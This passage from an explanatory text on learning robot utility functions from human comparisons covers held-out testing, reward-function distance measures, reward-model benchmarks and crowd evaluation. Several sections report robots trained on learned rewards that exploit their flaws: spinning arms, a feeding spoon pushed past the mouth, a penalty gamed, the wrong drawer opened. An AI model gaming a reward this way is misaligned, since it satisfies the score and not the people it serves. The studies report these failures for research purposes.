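
The result may also be slightly too high. The ranking and the choice of features used all 32 trajectories before any was left out, so each test case had influenced the features and the class boundaries. With three features and one ranking, the effect is probably small. A larger limitation is that every trajectory came from the same planner and the same job, so the test can't show whether the function would work for a different job, such as carrying a vase.

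### When a robot searches for the highest score

Even strict cross-validation takes its test cases from the same source as the training data. But a robot looks for the outcome that scores highest, which may be unlike anything in the survey. Suppose every shirt in a survey is between 20 and 30 centimetres wide, and people prefer the narrower ones because they fit in a drawer. A linear function gives width a negative weight and predicts preferences well on held-out shirts in the same range. A robot that maximises this function may roll the shirt into a tube narrower than any shirt in the survey.

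The more options a robot considers, the more likely it also is to choose one because a random error raised its score. If ten folds are equally good and the function's errors are independent and normally distributed, the top score is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high. With a thousand folds, it is about 3.2 standard deviations too high.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) measured how badly a learned utility function can fail on cases it was not fitted to. In each of three simulated tasks, the researchers used a known utility function to answer the comparisons. They generated 324 trajectories by making an expert program act at random for varying shares of the time, and fitted a neural network to all 52,326 pairs. They tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 separate trajectories, which avoids the leak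 described above. They then trained one robot on the learned function and another on the true one.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned function | Success with true function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned function gave a higher score to the robot that failed than to the one trained on the true function. In the reaching task, the failed robot scored 45.0 and the other scored 3.4. Better training on the learned function would therefore not have fixed these failures.

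The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In most training trajectories the spoon approached from the front, so moving it in that direction nearly always brought it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward a decrease in the signed difference between spoon and mouth rather than in the distance itself, so it kept rewarding the movement after the spoon had passed the mouth. A linear function of that signed difference would fail in the same way. An engineer could instead use the absolute distance as a feature, or a function that scores outcomes by their distance from an ideal, like the one Kingston and Egerstedt fitted. In the reaching task, fast-moving joints were weakly associated with good trajectories, so the robot folded its arm and spun.

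More comparisons helped only with feeding, where success rose from 5.7% with 780 pairs to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326. Success at scratching never exceeded 1.3%. In a fourth task, which mostly rewarded running fast, the functions learned from the two larger data sets broadly agreed with the true function, but the robot still ran poorly, apparently because its own training had failed.

Mistakes in the answers made the learned functions worse, often without lowering their test accuracy. Some functions with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs led to worse behaviour than functions that were fitted to less data and had 98.5% accuracy. Missing information did even more harm. In one feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the learned function's inputs included everything that mattered, but only 4% of the time when they included nothing about the food. The robot still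 brought the spoon to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way.

Tien and colleagues tried several remedies. In the reaching task, success rose almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features they removed. Removing features didn't help with feeding, because the misleading feature there was relevant. For scratching, adding a feature that recorded whether the robot had completed a proper scratch greatly improved the results, although the network already had all the measurements needed to work this out. Larger networks had mixed effects. Penalising the robot for straying from the training data made things worse, because the robot found ways to exploit the penalty as well.

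They also collected new comparisons as the robot learned. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest robot, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and continued training both the utility function and the robot. The test error stayed very low, but the robot still performed badly. They call this experiment preliminary, but it suggests that a few comparisons from each round may not be enough to correct a function already fitted to thousands of earlier ones.

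Software made all the comparisons in these experiments, so the functions failed even with perfectly consistent answers. Using a few well-chosen features would remove many of the false clues that a neural network can pick up, but it would not fix the problem with width in the shirt example.

### Comparing functions without training a robot

Testing a learned function by training a robot on it is slow, and the robot can do well even when the function ranks some outcomes wrongly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned function ranks them A, C, B. The robot goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes impossible, the robot will go to C, which the user likes least.

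When the true utility function is known, we can compare the learned function with it directly, but subtracting one from the other doesn't show whether their rankings agree. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a function by a large positive number changes its values but not its rankings. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions with nearly the same values and opposite rankings.

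Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC, ignores differences of scale. It also ignores potential shaping, in which a designer adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the robot leaves. Such bonuses can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a sample of transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′.
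2. Remove any shaping from both functions.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between their values over the sample.
4. Convert it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

Step 2 replaces each value R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S and S′ are random states, A is a random action and E means the average over them. If a bonus for entering s′ raises the original value, it lowers the average value of leaving s′ by a matching amount, so the two cancel. Functions that score only finished shirts have no steps to correct, and we can simply correlate their scores over a varied set of shirts. A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5, and a correlation of −1 gives 1.

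Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where a robot must get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned functions from numerical scores, from comparisons and by two versions of inverse reinforcement learning. They then measured each function's distance from the true one on two samples of transitions, one from random movement and one from a mix of random and expert movement. They also trained robots on each function and scored them by the true function, where scores closer to zero are better.

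| Function | Distance, random sample | Distance, mixed sample | Score in original maze | Score with wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| From numerical scores | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| From comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inverse RL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inverse RL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
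| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances predicted which of the learned functions would work, even after the researchers moved the wall. The researchers also designed a function called Mirage to make the measure fail. Mirage matches the true function except at one spot behind the wall, to which it assigns a higher value than to the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, so on the random sample Mirage looked better than every learned function, but the mixed sample revealed the flaw.

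This weakness also limits the guarantee that Gleave and colleagues proved. If the robot behaves optimally for the learned function, the utility it loses is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true function's values. K measures how much more often the best behaviour under either function visits any transition than the sample does. If the learned function attracts the robot to a place that the sample covers a thousand times too thinly, K is at least 1,000 and the guarantee is correspondingly weak.

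Tien and colleagues found this problem in their feeding task. On the training data, a function learned from error-prone answers was closer to the true function (a distance of 0.136) than one learned from perfect answers (0.165). On the states that robots visited while maximising the learned functions, the one learned from perfect answers was closer (0.130 versus 0.164), so an engineer who had only the training data would have picked the wrong function.

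Skalse and colleagues also object that EPIC's guarantee covers only optimal behaviour, while real robots usually behave less than optimally. They propose a family of measures, STARC, that give upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss for any behaviour. In their experiments, STARC distances tracked that loss more closely than EPIC did. However, STARC requires a model of how actions change the surroundings, which EPIC doesn't, and such a model is hard to build for cloth.

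Both measures need a true utility function for comparison, and none is available for real people. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing functions learned by different methods and trusting those that agree, but functions fitted to the same survey can easily share mistakes.

### General reward models on new tasks

Most recent work on generalisation concerns reward models that score how well a robot in a video followed a written instruction. These models cover many tasks, so researchers can leave whole tasks out of training and use them for testing. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made sure that no task description appeared in both the training and test data. Their test set has 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, and each episode has a human-checked score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). They measured how far the scores of 22 models were from the human-checked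 scores.

| Model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |

Error varied widely between data sources, which the averages don't show. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one set of recordings and 1.37 on another. RoboReward 8B, the best model overall, was off by 1.39 points on recordings of one two-armed robot. The task descriptions in the test data are new, but the robots and rooms may not be, because each source contributed to both training and test data.

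Results from Lee and colleagues show how a narrow test can mislead. They created extra examples of failure by pairing successful videos with the wrong instruction or cutting them short. Without these examples, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. But on RoboArena, a collection of real successes and failures, the error stayed about the same (0.797 compared with 0.806). A researcher who tested only on RoboArena would have concluded that the extra examples did not help. The benefit may be somewhat overstated, though, because they used the same method to create part of the test.

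In their experiments, reward models that scored better on held-out data tended to train better robots. Across three simulated tasks, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the trained robot's performance was 0.83. They then trained a real arm on two new tasks. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50% with RoboReward 8B, 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and 75% with human scores. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80% with RoboReward 8B, 45% with Gemini and 90% with human scores. Each figure comes from 20 attempts.

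This seems to contradict Tien and colleagues' findings, but the experiments differ in two ways that probably matter. Lee and colleagues compared models that ranged from untrained to well trained, whereas nearly all of Tien and colleagues' functions were more than 90% accurate, and at that level accuracy indicates little about the remaining errors. Lee and colleagues' training method also only steers a robot among movements it can already make, so the robot has less room to find strange ways of scoring highly.

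Generalisation also depends on how subtle the task is. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with human evaluators' scores for real robot videos. Given two videos with different human scores, the models favoured the one humans scored higher in 72% to 77% of cases for picking up and placing objects, but in only 52% to 62% for using tools. Guessing would give 50%. The models rewarded visible progress and missed faults such as spilled nuts. Showing one of them videos of failures, with a score for each moment, raised its accuracy by about 10 percentage points on the hardest tasks. Those videos came from the tested tasks, so the gain may not carry over to a task for which nobody has collected failures.

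### New robots and new surroundings

In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on 35 two-armed tasks, first with a standard robot and setting, then with another robot, then with different lighting, clutter and scenery. One measure is how often a successful attempt scores higher than a failed one. A harder measure pairs the video of a successful attempt with the true instruction and with four altered ones, which change the object, action, placement or some other requirement. The model must score the robot's progress higher under the true instruction than under all four altered ones, which would happen about 20% of the time by chance. The table gives both measures in per cent.

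| Model | Success: standard | New robot | New setting | Instruction: standard | New robot | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 90 | 92 | 90 | 70 | 68 | 70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90 | 90 | 89 | 47 | 38 | 41 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89 | 89 | 84 | 50 | 47 | 45 |
| Robometer 4B | 81 | 85 | 79 | 29 | 29 | 20 |
| ProcVLM, after one demonstration | 83 | 84 | 72 | 51 | 45 | 39 |
| RoboReward 8B | 31 | 32 | 27 | 13 | 11 | 9 |

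Changing the robot made little difference to how well the models recognised success. But for most of them, the robot was new only in that it wasn't the benchmark's standard one, and their training data may have included similar robots. ProcVLM is a clearer case because it had been adapted to one demonstration of each task by the standard robot in the standard setting. Its score held up with another robot but fell 11 points when the surroundings changed. RoboReward's scores are low partly because its whole-number scale produces ties, which count as errors.

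A model can also look good simply by giving higher scores as time passes. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a 2026 survey, warns that tests that use only steady, successful demonstrations can't detect this, so Liu and colleagues played successful videos forwards and then backwards. The scores of one model, TOPReward 32B, had a correlation of 0.94 with the order of events when the videos ran forwards, but only 0.25 when averaged over both directions, with falling scores expected in reverse. The same correlations for GPT-6.1 Sol were 0.99 and 0.96. Every model had difficulty scoring recoveries from mistakes. Even the best scored the whole sequence of error, correction and outcome correctly less than 40% of the time, which matters for folding because robots often have to flatten a shirt and start again.

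### Checking the robot's own mistakes

*Robometer* (2026) describes a reward model that learns from both comparisons between whole trajectories and estimates of progress. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer. Before the robot was trained, Robometer scored a successful attempt above a failed one 85% of the time, but this fell to 54%, close to chance, when the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high because about five in six failures were attempts that had accomplished little, which were easy to recognise.

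Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training with the simulator's record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and changed the wrong-drawer rate little. On a real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 8% before training, 24% after training with Robometer and 10% after training with the simulator's record. Success also rose on the real arm, so an engineer who checked only Robometer's accuracy and the robot's success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer openings.

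Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula much like the one for maximum entropy fitting. If training rewards high scores but penalises large changes in behaviour, the probability of a trajectory τ becomes proportional to

π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

where π₀(τ) is its probability before training, r(τ) is its score and β sets how strongly training resists change. When changes are small, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average for everything it can replace. At the start, successes averaged 0.64, wrong drawers 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Both successes and wrong drawers were therefore likely to increase, even though successes scored slightly higher.

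This suggests a check that an engineer can run before training. She lets the untrained robot make a few hundred attempts, sorts the failures by type and looks for any type that scores above average. In nine studies, the check correctly predicted whether training with the reward model would produce more wrong-object failures than training with the true record. Luo and colleagues made seven of those predictions before training. In one block-stacking task, the rate of stacking the wrong block rose from 20% to 69%, as predicted.

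In their repair, the software resets every object not named in the instruction to its starting position after each simulated attempt, redraws the images and has Robometer score them again. Opening the wrong drawer then adds nothing to the score. In the drawer task, this removed nearly all the increase in wrong-drawer openings and kept the gain in success. It would not help with a badly folded shirt, because the fault is in the object the robot was told to handle, which the software doesn't reset.

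## How can a learned utility be compared with the choices of many people?

Cross-validation can leave out shirts, garments or whole tasks, but the test answers often still come from the people who supplied the training data. To test whether a learned utility function also matches other people's choices, we show them pairs of outcomes and measure the agreement rate, which is the share of choices that favour the outcome with the higher utility. The next section reports agreement rates for folded shirts and chairs.

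### Running the test

Raters should be people who gave no training data. A function fitted to ten people's answers picks up some of their quirks along with the tastes they share with everyone else, so it will usually match their choices more often than strangers' choices. Neither shirt in a test pair should appear in the training data. Raters should also not know which shirt the function scores higher, because knowing could sway them.

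The person running the session can also reveal which option is which, so the best tests are double-blind. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) identified the two robot policies in each trial only by a network address, so even the robot's operator did not know which one was running.

Results for each rater are worth publishing alongside the average. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), six raters compared videos of two policies in 20 scenes for each of two tasks, with left and right positions randomised. All six preferred the same policy in most scenes, so the result did not depend on one or two raters with strong preferences. The researchers also tested for a bias towards the left or right video and found none. Six raters is still a small sample, since if each were equally likely to favour either policy, all six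 would favour the same one about 3% of the time.

Online workers may click without looking, so Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, required them to judge at least 8 of 10 quiz pairs correctly. Before choosing between two robots, workers also had to describe what each one did. Each quiz pair had an obvious winner. A quiz made of close pairs would screen out people who disagree with the researchers, and the agreement rate among those who remained would be too high.

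The wording of the question also matters. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* asked raters to consider, among other things, whether a clip would make good data for intelligent robots. That suits a study of training data, but a survey meant to learn which shirt people would rather find in a drawer should ask about that preference directly.

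### Votes, majorities and rankings

Suppose many people compare three pairs of shirts, and their votes split 90/10, 70/30 and 55/45. The table shows the share of votes that agree with each of three invented utility functions.

| Pair | Sides with every majority | Misses the last majority | Misses the first majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 70/30 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 55/45 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
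| **All votes** | **71.7%** | **68.3%** | **45.0%** |
| **Majorities** | **3 of 3** | **2 of 3** | **2 of 3** |

No single ranking can agree with more than 71.7% of these votes, the agreement ceiling, because on each pair it can at most agree with the larger group. A function that contradicts the majority on only the last pair comes within about 3 percentage points of the ceiling, yet it gets a third of the majorities wrong. Counting majorities gives the same score to a function that contradicts the majority on only the first pair, which is a much worse mistake because it goes against 90% of people.

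Close majorities are unreliable in small surveys. If the true split is 55/45 and only five people answer, their majority will differ from the true one about 41% of the time. A learned utility function that correctly predicts the true majority can therefore be marked wrong.

The ceiling is lower if the majorities form a cycle. Suppose the three pairs come from three shirts, and 90% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 55% prefer C to A. No ranking can match all three majorities. The best ranking contradicts only the narrowest one, C over A, so the ceiling falls to 68.3%.

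We can compare whole rankings with Kendall's tau, the rank correlation that Xie and colleagues applied to videos. It scores each pair of items +1 if the two rankings put them in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders, then averages the scores. Suppose the function ranks four shirts A, B, C, D and people's combined ranking is B, A, D, C. Both rankings place A and B above C and D, so they agree on four of the six pairs. They disagree about A and B and about C and D, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Without ties, tau is twice the agreement rate minus 1, and the agreement rate here is 67%.

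Tau can also measure how much people agree with each other. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers rank sets of four AI-generated images on nine criteria. The average tau between two designers ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for whether the image contained the right text, which means they agreed on only 55% to 61% of pairs. A learned function with a low tau may therefore be close to the best possible.

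### Estimating the ceiling

Researchers often judge a learned function against the rate at which two people agree. For example, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites human agreement rates of 76% for comparisons of text summaries and 73% for answers to general instructions. But two people with different tastes will agree with each other less often than a good function agrees with either of them. In the example with three pairs, two randomly chosen people would give the same answer 63.5% of the time, well below the ceiling of 71.7%. A function that scores 68% there exceeds the human figure simply by choosing the more popular answers. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that agreement between two essay markers likewise generally understates what a model could reach.

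Small panels cause the opposite error. Zhu and colleagues give a ceiling of 74.1%, the average size of the majority among their five designers. But five votes can't split evenly, and the majority would average about 69% even if all five designers tossed coins. The agreement between two designers gives a fairer estimate, and the reported taus put it at about 57.6% on average. If a share p of designers prefers one image, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 57.6% when p is about 0.695, and the ceiling would be lower if p varied between pairs of images. So we shouldn't expect any ranking to match more than about 70% of votes from further designers like these.

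Some studies compare a function with people's average ratings instead of their votes. More raters then raise the ceiling on how well a model can do, because the averages become steadier. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) had about 7.4 ratings per image from raters who disagreed a great deal, and it estimates that even a perfect model's scores would correlate at only 0.737 with the average ratings. The actual model reached 0.262, or 35% of that ceiling. By the standard formula, 30 ratings per image would raise the ceiling to about 0.91. More raters would not raise the ceiling for individual votes, because adding people does not reduce their disagreement.

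*TripScore* (2025), which concerns travel plans, adjusts the model's score for human error. The model gave the same answer as a person 60% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 72% of the time. If there is a right answer, and people choose it 84% of the time and otherwise pick one of the two wrong answers at random, then the model is right 69% of the time. This correction is reasonable if people disagree because they make mistakes. But if 55 people like a loosely folded collar and 45 don't, nobody has made a mistake, and the correction doesn't apply because there is no right answer.

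### Easy pairs and hard pairs

The choice of test pairs can change the agreement rate more than the choice of function. In the Bradley–Terry model, about 95% of people pick the better shirt when the difference in utility is 3, and about 55% do when it is 0.2. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) similarly simulates careless raters who give more wrong answers when two options have similar scores. A function that ranks every shirt correctly will agree with 91% of votes if nine tenths of the test pairs have the large difference and the rest have the small one, but with 59% if those proportions are reversed.

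Researchers should therefore draw test pairs at random from those the robot will choose between, or report results for obvious and close pairs separately. Dividing the agreement rate by the ceiling also helps, because the ceiling changes with the difficulty of the pairs. The function is at the ceiling in both of these tests.

Task difficulty has a similar effect when robots perform the task during the test. Atreya and colleagues point out that a task that is very easy or very hard for both policies does little to show which is better. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that robots succeeded at 30.7% of the tasks people rated 1 to 4 for difficulty on a ten-point scale, but only 0.4% of those rated 9 or 10, so nearly every comparison on the hardest tasks is between two failures.

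### Three hundred raters and ten pairs

If 300 people answer the same ten pairs, the survey has 3,000 answers and looks very precise. It does give a precise figure for those ten pairs. But the function may happen to do well on them and badly on others, and more raters can't reveal that. The variance of the agreement rate is roughly

σ²(pairs)/P + σ²(raters)/R + σ²(rest)/N

where P, R and N are the numbers of pairs, raters and answers. The three σ² terms measure how much agreement varies from pair to pair, from rater to rater, and for all other reasons. Suppose agreement varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and between raters with one of 5 points, and that σ²(rest) is 0.17. With 300 raters and ten pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 12.5 points either way. If the same 300 people each answered ten pairs out of a pool of 300, the margin would shrink to 2.8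 points for the same number of answers. An analyst who treated all 3,000 answers as independent would report 1.6 points in both cases.

When the variances are unknown, we can estimate the margin by resampling the survey itself:

1. Draw as many raters as the survey had, at random and with replacement, so that some come up twice and others not at all.
2. Draw the pairs in the same way.
3. Recalculate the agreement rate. An answer counts twice if its rater came up twice, and four times if its pair did too.
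4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Pairs that share a shirt aren't independent, so it is safer to resample shirts when the same ones appear in many pairs.

Jangir and colleagues collected 8,749 comparisons, but from only 70 simulated scenes. Their uncertainty formula treats each comparison as independent, even though many share a scene, so their intervals are probably too narrow for predicting how the robots would rank in new scenes.

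### Coactive learning and PlanIt

Robotics researchers began comparing learned functions with outside judgements on a larger scale in the 2010s. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, used a method called coactive learning to teach a two-armed Baxter robot to move groceries at a checkout. The robot proposes a movement and the user answers with a slightly better one, either by picking it from a list or by pushing the arm at one point along its path. The update to the weights is simple:

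new w = old w + φ(user's movement) − φ(robot's movement)

The user never has to show the best possible movement. The average loss of utility still shrinks towards zero if her corrections go, on average, a fixed fraction of the way towards that movement.

To test the learned functions, an expert rated 1,300 movements from 1 to 5. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, added 35 household tasks to the 16 checkout tasks, along with 2,100 more rated movements. Their measure, nDCG, gives the most weight to the top of the ranking, which suits a robot that carries out only its first choice. In its simplest form, it divides the rating of the function's first choice by the rating of the best movement available. These are the averages over 20 rounds of feedback:

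| Method | Checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Path planning without preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Coactive learning | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The advantage is large, but the scale slightly inflates every method's score because even a movement with the lowest rating scores at least 0.2. The checkout figures also measure agreement with a single expert, so they are weak evidence about shoppers in general.

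Five students who had no part in the research then each trained Baxter on ten checkout tasks, taking about five and a half minutes per task. They rated their own results and one another's. The two ratings differed by 0.6 points on average, which Jain and colleagues take as a sign that preferences varied slightly. However, that figure ignores which rating was higher. Two of the five students rated the others' results above their own, and the average ratings were 3.8 for their own results and 3.6 for the others'.

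In *PlanIt*, Jain, Das and colleagues (2014) turned from individual users to a crowd. They built 122 virtual bedrooms and living rooms with people doing activities such as watching television, talking and working, and posted online 2,500 short videos of a robot moving through these rooms. Visitors marked stretches of each video as good, neutral or bad. The researchers used these labels to learn a 30-parameter cost function for where a robot should not go during each activity, such as just in front of someone watching television.

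For the test, each video was given the score of its worst stretch, so one bad moment gave the whole video a low score. The researchers counted how often a function ranked a worse video above a better one. No function was tested on rooms used to train it.

| Function | Errors in bedrooms | Errors in living rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52% | 48% |
| Keep away from objects | 46% | 42% |
| Coactive learning | 33% | 34% |
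| Hand-written count of interruptions | 30% | 23% |
| PlanIt, trained on the same type of room | 32% | 19% |
| PlanIt, trained on the other type | 27% | 17% |

PlanIt made the fewest errors, and its error rate fell as more people contributed labels. But it beat the hand-written count of interruptions by only 3 points in bedrooms and 6 in living rooms, with standard errors of 4 to 6 points, so the case for learning over careful rule-writing is weaker than the ranking suggests. PlanIt had also learned from more rooms than the coactive function.

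The test held out rooms but not people, so some people may have labelled both the training and test data. It also skipped pairs of videos with equal scores, which were probably the hardest to tell apart. Since each video's score seems to have come from one person, we can't tell how much people disagreed, or how close the 17% error is to the lowest possible.

### Crowd and multi-site tests since 2025

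Most large tests now compare whole robot policies. In *RoboArena*, evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks, ran two policies from the same starting position and said which they preferred. They made 612 comparisons among seven policies. After each one, they also ran the other five policies on the same task and scored every policy's progress from 0 to 100, which gave a reference ranking based on 4,284 attempts. The ranking from pairwise preferences matched this reference much better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. However, the preferences had an advantage over the conventional test because they came from the same tasks and evaluators as the reference.

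Evaluators regularly gave two attempts the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because the robot moved faster or more confidently. A utility function fitted only to progress would miss these preferences.

Jangir and colleagues hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to compare videos of six policies in simulation. The workers' ranking exactly matched one based on progress scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. Six policies can be ordered in 720 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But two judges can rank the policies identically and still disagree about many individual videos, because their differences average out.

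*RoboColosseum* is the largest of these studies on real robots. Between September and October 2026, paid operators made 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. To see whether the rankings depended on the sites, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two halves and ranked the models separately in each. For a research-grade arm and a two-armed robot, the halves agreed on about 85% of pairs of models. For a cheap single arm, they agreed on only 59%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Different sites could easily have produced a different ranking for that arm.

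Nguyen and colleagues also measured how many comparisons a stable ranking needs. Rankings from random subsets of about 1,100 comparisons agreed with the full ranking on 90% of pairs of models, and reaching 95% took about 4,750. These figures are somewhat too low, because each subset is part of the data it is checked against, and 4,750 comparisons are more than four fifths of the total. When the researchers instead chose the most uncertain pairs of models to compare next, agreement reached 90% after 400 to 500 comparisons.

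Rankings did not carry over from one robot to another. Nguyen and colleagues ranked five policies, all trained on the same demonstrations, by their progress on each of four robots. They measured agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, and got 0.24. Four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, so the result shows no sign of agreement, although they call it weak agreement. The tasks also differed between robots, so differences in the robots' bodies may not explain why the rankings differed.

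The main *RoboColosseum* ranking uses task success, but the operators also recorded their preferences. A researcher can test a utility function on data like these by scoring both recordings in each comparison and counting how often the preferred one scores higher. She can't estimate a ceiling for this rate from *RoboColosseum* because every comparison used a different task and had one judge. The Mechanical Turk data are more promising because, if each policy made one attempt per scene, about eight people judged each pair of videos.

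### Should a household robot follow the majority?

One could argue that a robot that folds laundry in one home should learn from its owner alone, and that a high agreement rate is the wrong goal. In the example with three pairs, if people's answers to different pairs are unrelated, only 35% of them side with the majority all three times. The function at the agreement ceiling always sides with the majority, so it would get at least one pair wrong for almost two thirds of owners.

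Averages can also hide people who consistently differ from the rest. In both of Zhu and colleagues' panels, one designer differed from the others on most of the criteria. Zhu and colleagues argue that the panels did not split into opposing camps, because the majority preferences formed fewer cycles than random answers would. But two camps with exactly opposite rankings would produce no cycles, since among five raters the larger camp wins every pair. A later section covers models that learn a separate function for each such group.

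A utility function fitted to many people gives a robot a reasonable start, and its owner's corrections can then adjust it. The usual argument for this approach is that an owner won't answer hundreds of questions before her robot starts work. The coactive studies support it. Functions that had already learned from other tasks started out better on a new task than untrained ones, and further feedback brought both to about the same level. In the checkout study, users needed about five rounds of feedback to improve on a function fitted to an expert's ratings. Two of the five users had given that function's results low marks, possibly because their tastes differed from the expert's.

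Which side is right therefore depends on how much owners differ and how many corrections they are willing to make. Five students are too few to settle either point. A larger study could fit a shared function to everyone's answers except one person's. It could then add her answers a few at a time, updating both the shared function and one that started without other people's answers. Testing both on her remaining answers, and repeating this for each person, would show how long the shared start helps and for which people it does harm.

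## What did the studies of folded shirts and chairs find?

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, used video to learn people's everyday preferences in two studies. In *Inferring Forces and Learning Human Utilities From Videos* (2016), Zhu, Jiang and colleagues taught a vision system where people like to sit, with a utility function that scores how a seat feels to a person's body. In *Learning Human Utility from Video Demonstrations for Deductive Planning in Robotics* (2017), Shukla, He and colleagues gave a robot a utility function that scores the state of an object, in this case a folded T-shirt.

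### What makes a seat worth choosing

Some earlier programs looked for chairs by fitting a typical sitting figure to the shapes in a room. This can show which objects a person could sit on, but not why she would choose one over others that are closer. Zhu and colleagues described each possible way of sitting by three kinds of features.

Spatial features record the distances and directions between the person and nearby objects, and among the objects themselves. For example, they capture whether someone is facing the monitor on a desk. The researchers labelled the objects by hand, and separated some cluttered ones by hand too.

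A second feature measures how hard the seat is to reach. The software flattens the room into a map seen from above, gives free floor a travel weight of one and treats furniture as impassable. It scatters points over the free floor, links them into a network and finds the shortest route to the seat from a starting position, such as the door. More points give a finer route but take longer to compute.

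The remaining features are forces and pressures on 14 parts of the body. Cameras can't measure these, so the researchers simulated them. They used a Kinect, a camera that also measures depth, to record people sitting, and grouped the postures into seven average poses. They turned each stick figure into a solid body with more than 2,000 points, placed it in a scanned room and let gravity pull it down until it came to rest. Room scans tend to have gaps, so they first converted each scan into a closed surface, which the program needed to detect whether part of the body had sunk into a chair.

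Where the body sinks into the furniture, the simulation applies a force to push it back out. Each point at depth d gains an energy of ½kd², which produces a force of kd. The published value of k is 10,000 newtons per metre, so the force on a point one millimetre deep is 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. To estimate the pressure on each body part, the software adds up the forces on it and divides by the number of points involved.

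Once a person's body is still, the upward forces on it must equal its weight, in an armchair or on the floor. The force features therefore describe how a seat distributes that weight. An armchair supports some of it through the lower arms, while a bench puts nearly all of it on the hips and legs.

The simulated body is crude, with the density of water, no bones and the same stiffness throughout. The paper gives that stiffness as 0.15 kilopascals, roughly the pressure under 1.5 centimetres of water. A body that soft would collapse under its own weight, but the simulated bodies settle into stable poses, so the figure is probably a misprint.

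### From one choice to thousands of comparisons

A video shows the seat a person took but not how she felt about the others. Zhu and colleagues filled the gap with what they call the rational-choice assumption, that people choose nearly the best option available. For every room they generated more than 4,000 alternatives by trying all seven poses at random positions and angles. They threw out any that closely resembled what people had really done, because a near-copy of a good choice would make a misleading bad example. They then looked for weights w that satisfy as many of these inequalities as possible:

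w·φ(G*) > w·φ(Gᵢ)

G* is the observed way of sitting, Gᵢ is one of the imagined alternatives, and φ lists the features. They approximated the answer with a ranking SVM. Unlike Joachims's version, theirs squares the slack in both the objective and the constraints, but the solutions are the same.
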